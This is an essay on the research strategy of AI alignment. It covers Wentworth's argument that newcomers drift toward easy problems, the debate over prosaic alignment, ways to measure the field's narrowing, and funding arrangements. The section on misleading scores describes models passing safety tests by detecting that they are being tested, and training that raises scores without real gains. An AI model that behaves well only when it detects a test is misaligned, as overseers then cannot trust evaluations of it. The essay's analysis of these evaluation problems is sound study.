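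Kwa and Wentworth could agree on every estimate of tractability and still disagree about what to work on, because the better choice depends on whether safety requires solving both an easy problem and a hard one, or only one of them. Suppose the field has a 95% chance of solving the easy problem and a 5% chance of solving the hard one, and one more researcher could raise the first chance by one percentage point or the second by half a point. If safety requires both solutions, the chance of success is the product of the two. Working on the easy problem then adds 0.05 points to the total, and working on the hard one adds 0.475, nearly ten times as much. If either solution would be enough, working on the easy problem adds 0.95 points, 38 times the 0.025 points from working on the hard one.

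Wentworth does not argue in the postmortem that the hard problems are unavoidable. He refers readers to his earlier posts and an essay by Nate Soares, and says answering every researcher's defence of their work would take hundreds of pages. Kwa replies that the earlier posts don't sufficiently explain the conclusion. The postmortem therefore gives a plausible account of how a field could drift toward easy problems, but little reason to think these particular easy problems are the wrong ones.

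Leo Gao, another commenter, pointed out that most work in many fields is weak, often predictably so, while a few people do good work anyway. By that standard, a large amount of poor alignment research is normal. This is a fair answer to anyone who judges a field by its average paper, but it is less reassuring about an influx, which could leave the few good researchers with less money or make them harder to find.

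Kwa also said that Wentworth had facts wrong, such as the technical backgrounds of MATS fellows. MATS's figures partly support Kwa, since more than a quarter of applicants in a recent cohort had a doctoral-level education. Wentworth could answer that few of those doctorates were in physics, but that is a different complaint from saying that the field recruits undergraduates.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who has recruited for AI safety in France, doubted that physicists would do better. He had organised a symposium for mathematics olympiad medallists and students from the École normale supérieure, one of the country's most selective institutions. The people who later succeeded in the field were motivated, already knew the arguments about AI risk and shared their work online, but they were not the most brilliant. Segerie also mentioned Scott Aaronson, a leading theoretical computer scientist who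 spent time at OpenAI and, in Segerie's view, used familiar techniques on problems of limited importance. This evidence is one recruiter's recollection of a few cases. Segerie expects the objection that his students were too young to test a proposal about postdoctoral researchers, but he considers even this limited experience better evidence than Wentworth's speculation. The physicists who entered phage research offer Wentworth some support, but the successful ones usually spent years learning biology among biologists.

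One reader thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked useful for the main problem. Another, who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety, thought the vast majority were doing whatever was tractable and comfortable. Both could be right, because the first was talking mostly about established organisations such as METR and the second about everyone they met. A third reader, who reviewed the postmortem favourably, thought its account of newcomers turning away was insightful but objected to treating alignment as one big problem to attack directly. This reviewer thought people with well-developed research taste could do great work by following their curiosity.

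Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who shares many of Wentworth's worries, made a more moderate version of the argument. He accepts that working on whatever is tractable can be a good way for a large preparadigmatic field to make progress, and he even thinks the alignment field of 2024 would eventually have solved the real problems that way. But he objects that this would take a very long time and that AI developers will not wait. If he is right, alignment researchers could run out of time using the habits that served early electricians well enough over several decades.

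### What would count as narrowing

One way to measure narrowing in shares is to calculate the effective number of subjects,

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

where each s is the share of researchers working on one subject. Four subjects of equal size give 4, and one subject with everybody in it gives 1. Suppose a field has 100 researchers in three subjects, with 50, 30 and 20 people. Its effective number is about 2.6. If 300 engineers arrive and 290 of them join the largest subject, with five joining each of the others, the subjects have 340, 35 and 25 people and the effective number falls to about 1.4. By this measure the field is much narrower, although every subject has grown.

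Alignment research narrows in absolute numbers only if some subject within it loses researchers. Losing ten of its 25 researchers would damage a subject more than a shrinking share of the field would, especially if those ten included most of the people able to supervise beginners.

On present data, safety research is concentrated in a few experimental subjects, which account for most conference papers. Agent foundations, the most theoretical subject, accounts for about one in a hundred. The clearest absolute loss of research came when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stopped working on agent foundations, but engineers did not displace its researchers. Kwa says that many approaches to agent foundations are growing, which is possible because the published counts miss many theorists.

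A direct test of Wentworth's selection model would require tracking newcomers by the problem they started on. If the model is right, people who begin with a hard problem should leave or switch more often than those who begin with an easy one. Fellowship records show that roughly four in five alumni stay in AI safety, but that figure does not separate them by subject. Even a large difference in departures would prove only that selection happens. Alice was right that she was making no progress, so her leaving hurt the field only if she would have made progress with more time or if somebody could have built on what she had learned.

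### Whether work on current models will help with stronger ones

Much of the argument about easy problems is about prosaic alignment, or aligning AI systems built with roughly today's methods. *Prosaic AI alignment*, a retrospective by Morgan S (2026), reprints the 2016 essay in which Paul Christiano argued for it. Christiano thought people might build human-level AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Nobody knew how to align such a system, and building it would not necessarily make the problem easier, so he considered this scenario a natural priority. He rejected the claim that researchers could do nothing useful until they knew more about what powerful AI would look like.

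Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities start to apply very broadly but its alignment does not spread equally well. Properties that researchers had established earlier would then break, so the results would not carry over. Evan Hubinger, who wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) for colleagues at Anthropic before publishing it, thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

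Others think the present approach is good enough. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he had left his AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* points out that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments rather than theory, and predicts that alignment will go the same way. Optimists also expect developers to fail many times and learn from each failure, as bridge builders do after a collapse. That works if people notice the failures and survive them, which Soares and Wentworth doubt.

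Critics have long argued that prosaic alignment does harm, and people in the field were debating this again in late 2026. Halberstadt (2026) summarises the critics' case in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*. They argue that alignment staff help companies release models sooner, because a company must align a model at least superficially before it can sell it. The staff may also prevent a frightening but survivable accident that would have persuaded people to pause AI research. Supporters of prosaic alignment reply that researchers are learning things that may help with much stronger systems. At the least, they say, the work should let people use AI a generation or two more advanced, which could then speed up alignment research.

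Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, gives historical evidence for the critics in *What just happened?* (2026). Around 2018, Christiano and others proposed several methods, including debate, for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. According to Ngo, the same researchers then did engineering that had little to do with those proposals. They trained language models on people's ratings of their answers, and people preferred one such model's answers to those of a model with more than 100 times as many parameters. Another project taught a model to browse the web, partly on the theory that models would be more honest if they could look things up. That project became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose release brought many billions of dollars into AI development.

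Ngo thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same work. Christiano disputes part of this and believes ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if its developers had trained it only on examples of good dialogue. A commenter on the earlier part of Ngo's history suggested a simpler explanation, that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment. If so, people who wanted to help with alignment drifted toward capabilities for the same reason that Bob kept working on debate. Ngo's account shows that people who know the theory well can drift this way. Nobody can say how AI would have developed without them, and Ngo isn't confident that speeding it up has been bad for the world.

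The theoretical alternative also has weaknesses. In the same comments, an early contributor to agent foundations described it as an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI systems companies are now developing. Another commenter doubted that anything as complicated as intelligence could have a simple theory like those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. His examples are all subjects where a simple theory was eventually found, and he grants that some fields remain messy.

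Halberstadt agrees that today's methods will not work on a superintelligence, but still supports them. *Why I support prosaic alignment* (2026) points out that AI systems aligned only by such methods have proved the Riemann hypothesis without causing too much harm. He expects that a descendant of these systems will solve alignment, if anything does. Theorists should therefore break alignment into concrete mathematical questions that AI can work on. A few theorists could then accomplish a lot, provided they choose good questions. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century, and they can check a proof of it line by line. A proof in alignment theory can be just as rigorous and still be useless if its assumptions don't hold for the AI systems that companies build.

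His more practical advice to engineers is that refusing an alignment job at Anthropic or Google DeepMind because they are worried will not slow the company down, since both have plenty of talented applicants. Somebody equally skilled will take the job, he says, and put more effort into getting the current model released. A commenter, RationalElf, replied that such jobs sometimes go unfilled or go to weaker candidates. RationalElf added that if the companies could replace anyone, worried engineers would do more good at places like METR, which also need staff. On either view, where engineers work affects which problems they work on, so an influx into product teams would narrow the field more than the same number of people spread among independent organisations.

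### Why a misleading score costs more here

People who use a bad translation program usually find out, because somebody eventually reads the translation. But a safety test may be meant to predict behaviour in situations that people cannot observe or that would be too dangerous to allow. A model can pass such a test without having the property it is meant to measure, for example because the developer trained the model on similar cases or because the model detected that it was being tested.

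Making the test longer doesn't always help. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it fails to detect that it is being tested, and it detects this 90% of the time. If its detections in 50 test cases were independent, the chance that it would behave well in all of them would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so the test would almost certainly expose it. But suppose all 50 cases came from one template, and the model either detects the template's stilted wording in every case or never does. It would then pass 90% of the time, and 5,000 more cases from the template would make no difference. Engineers are good at producing more cases, but a second team with a different idea of how to test the property would contribute more, so narrowing the research makes misleading scores harder to identify.

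A score can also mislead by measuring the wrong thing. Ren and colleagues examined this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary benchmarks into a single measure of capability, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark followed it. One standard way to do this is to rank the models on both measures and compute

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

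where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5 on a safety test. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The safety test tells a developer little that the capability ranking did not. If the safety ranks were 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences would add up to 26 and ρ would be −0.3, so the test would be measuring something else, or nothing consistent.

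Scores on many safety benchmarks, including a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, correlated strongly with capability. Scores on others barely rose with capability, or fell. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, which they called safetywashing. A high correlation suggests that the property being measured will improve without special effort, so safety researchers could spend their time elsewhere. It does not prove that the benchmark is worthless, because more capable models might be safer in that respect.

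Later work has confirmed that safety scores need outside checks. *Teaching Claude Why*, for instance, found that some training raised scores on a test without improving results in separate audits. The models Ren and colleagues studied are now old, and the correlations the researchers found may not hold for current systems or for tests of AI agents.

Scores can narrow research even when they are accurate. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a concern about studies of a model's internal workings that have to be justified by improving a metric. Such studies improve the metric more slowly than simpler methods do. Researchers also can't use them to pursue understanding for its own sake, because the metric determines which lines of research continue.

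### Arrangements that might protect slower work

Wentworth's favourite example of a separate venue is ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. He said that most people there saw ways to approach the hard problems, and that many were making progress. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise it, was flattered but uneasy. He thinks theory is neglected, but he also values much of the experimental work that Wentworth dismisses and expects theory to produce results by engaging with it. Adam Shai, who also disagrees with much of the mainstream, warned fellow critics against settling into being outsiders with interesting ideas and no results.

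History supports a partial separation. Sydney's radio astronomers could correct Cambridge's because they had their own instruments, but both groups accepted the same evidence about where a source was. The phage group, which had its own meetings and methods, was slow to act on outside evidence that genes are made of DNA. A theory conference could protect mistakes as well as unusual ideas, so it would help if its members regularly had to explain some result that experimenters cared about.

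The evidence for long grants is better, though it comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which supports people for several years and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute's scientists produced influential papers at a much higher rate and explored more new subjects. But the institute chose people with outstanding records, which most newcomers to alignment don't have. A funder who gave a newcomer five years would have trouble telling whether that person was close to an idea or stuck. It would probably do better to reserve such grants for people who had already shown some progress on a hard problem, even if they had published little.

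The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which opened in 2025 with about £15 million and grants of up to £1 million, also tries to widen the field. It invites researchers from subjects such as complexity theory, game theory and cryptography to work on alignment with the methods they already know. This resembles Wentworth's plan to recruit people with deep technical training, but does not require them to form a separate community. The project funds experimental work as well as theory. Its first grants are too recent to show whether the recipients will stay in the field.

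Entry courses could introduce engineers to problems they would not otherwise notice. The phage course shows that a few weeks of training can bring people into a young field, though it also got them used to viruses in which they could not observe one important phenomenon. Wentworth's experience suggests that no short course can prepare people for the hardest problems. Segerie's experience suggests that organisers should select for motivation and judgement as well as raw ability. A course that taught several rival ways of posing the alignment problem might preserve more variety than teaching everybody to run the same experiment, but it would leave students less ready for a job.

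Independent replication would suit engineers best, because an engineer could finish a project within one grant and publish it whatever the result. Such checks can overturn published conclusions. When machine learning researchers retuned competing designs with equal care, they found that an old one did best. AI agents have also made experiments much easier to rebuild. An exact copy would mostly catch bugs and lucky runs, but a team that rebuilt a safety test with new scenarios and wording could also find out whether the original result depended on features of the test that models had learned to recognise. Replication doesn't help lines of research that have no results to check, so theorists would still need separate funding.
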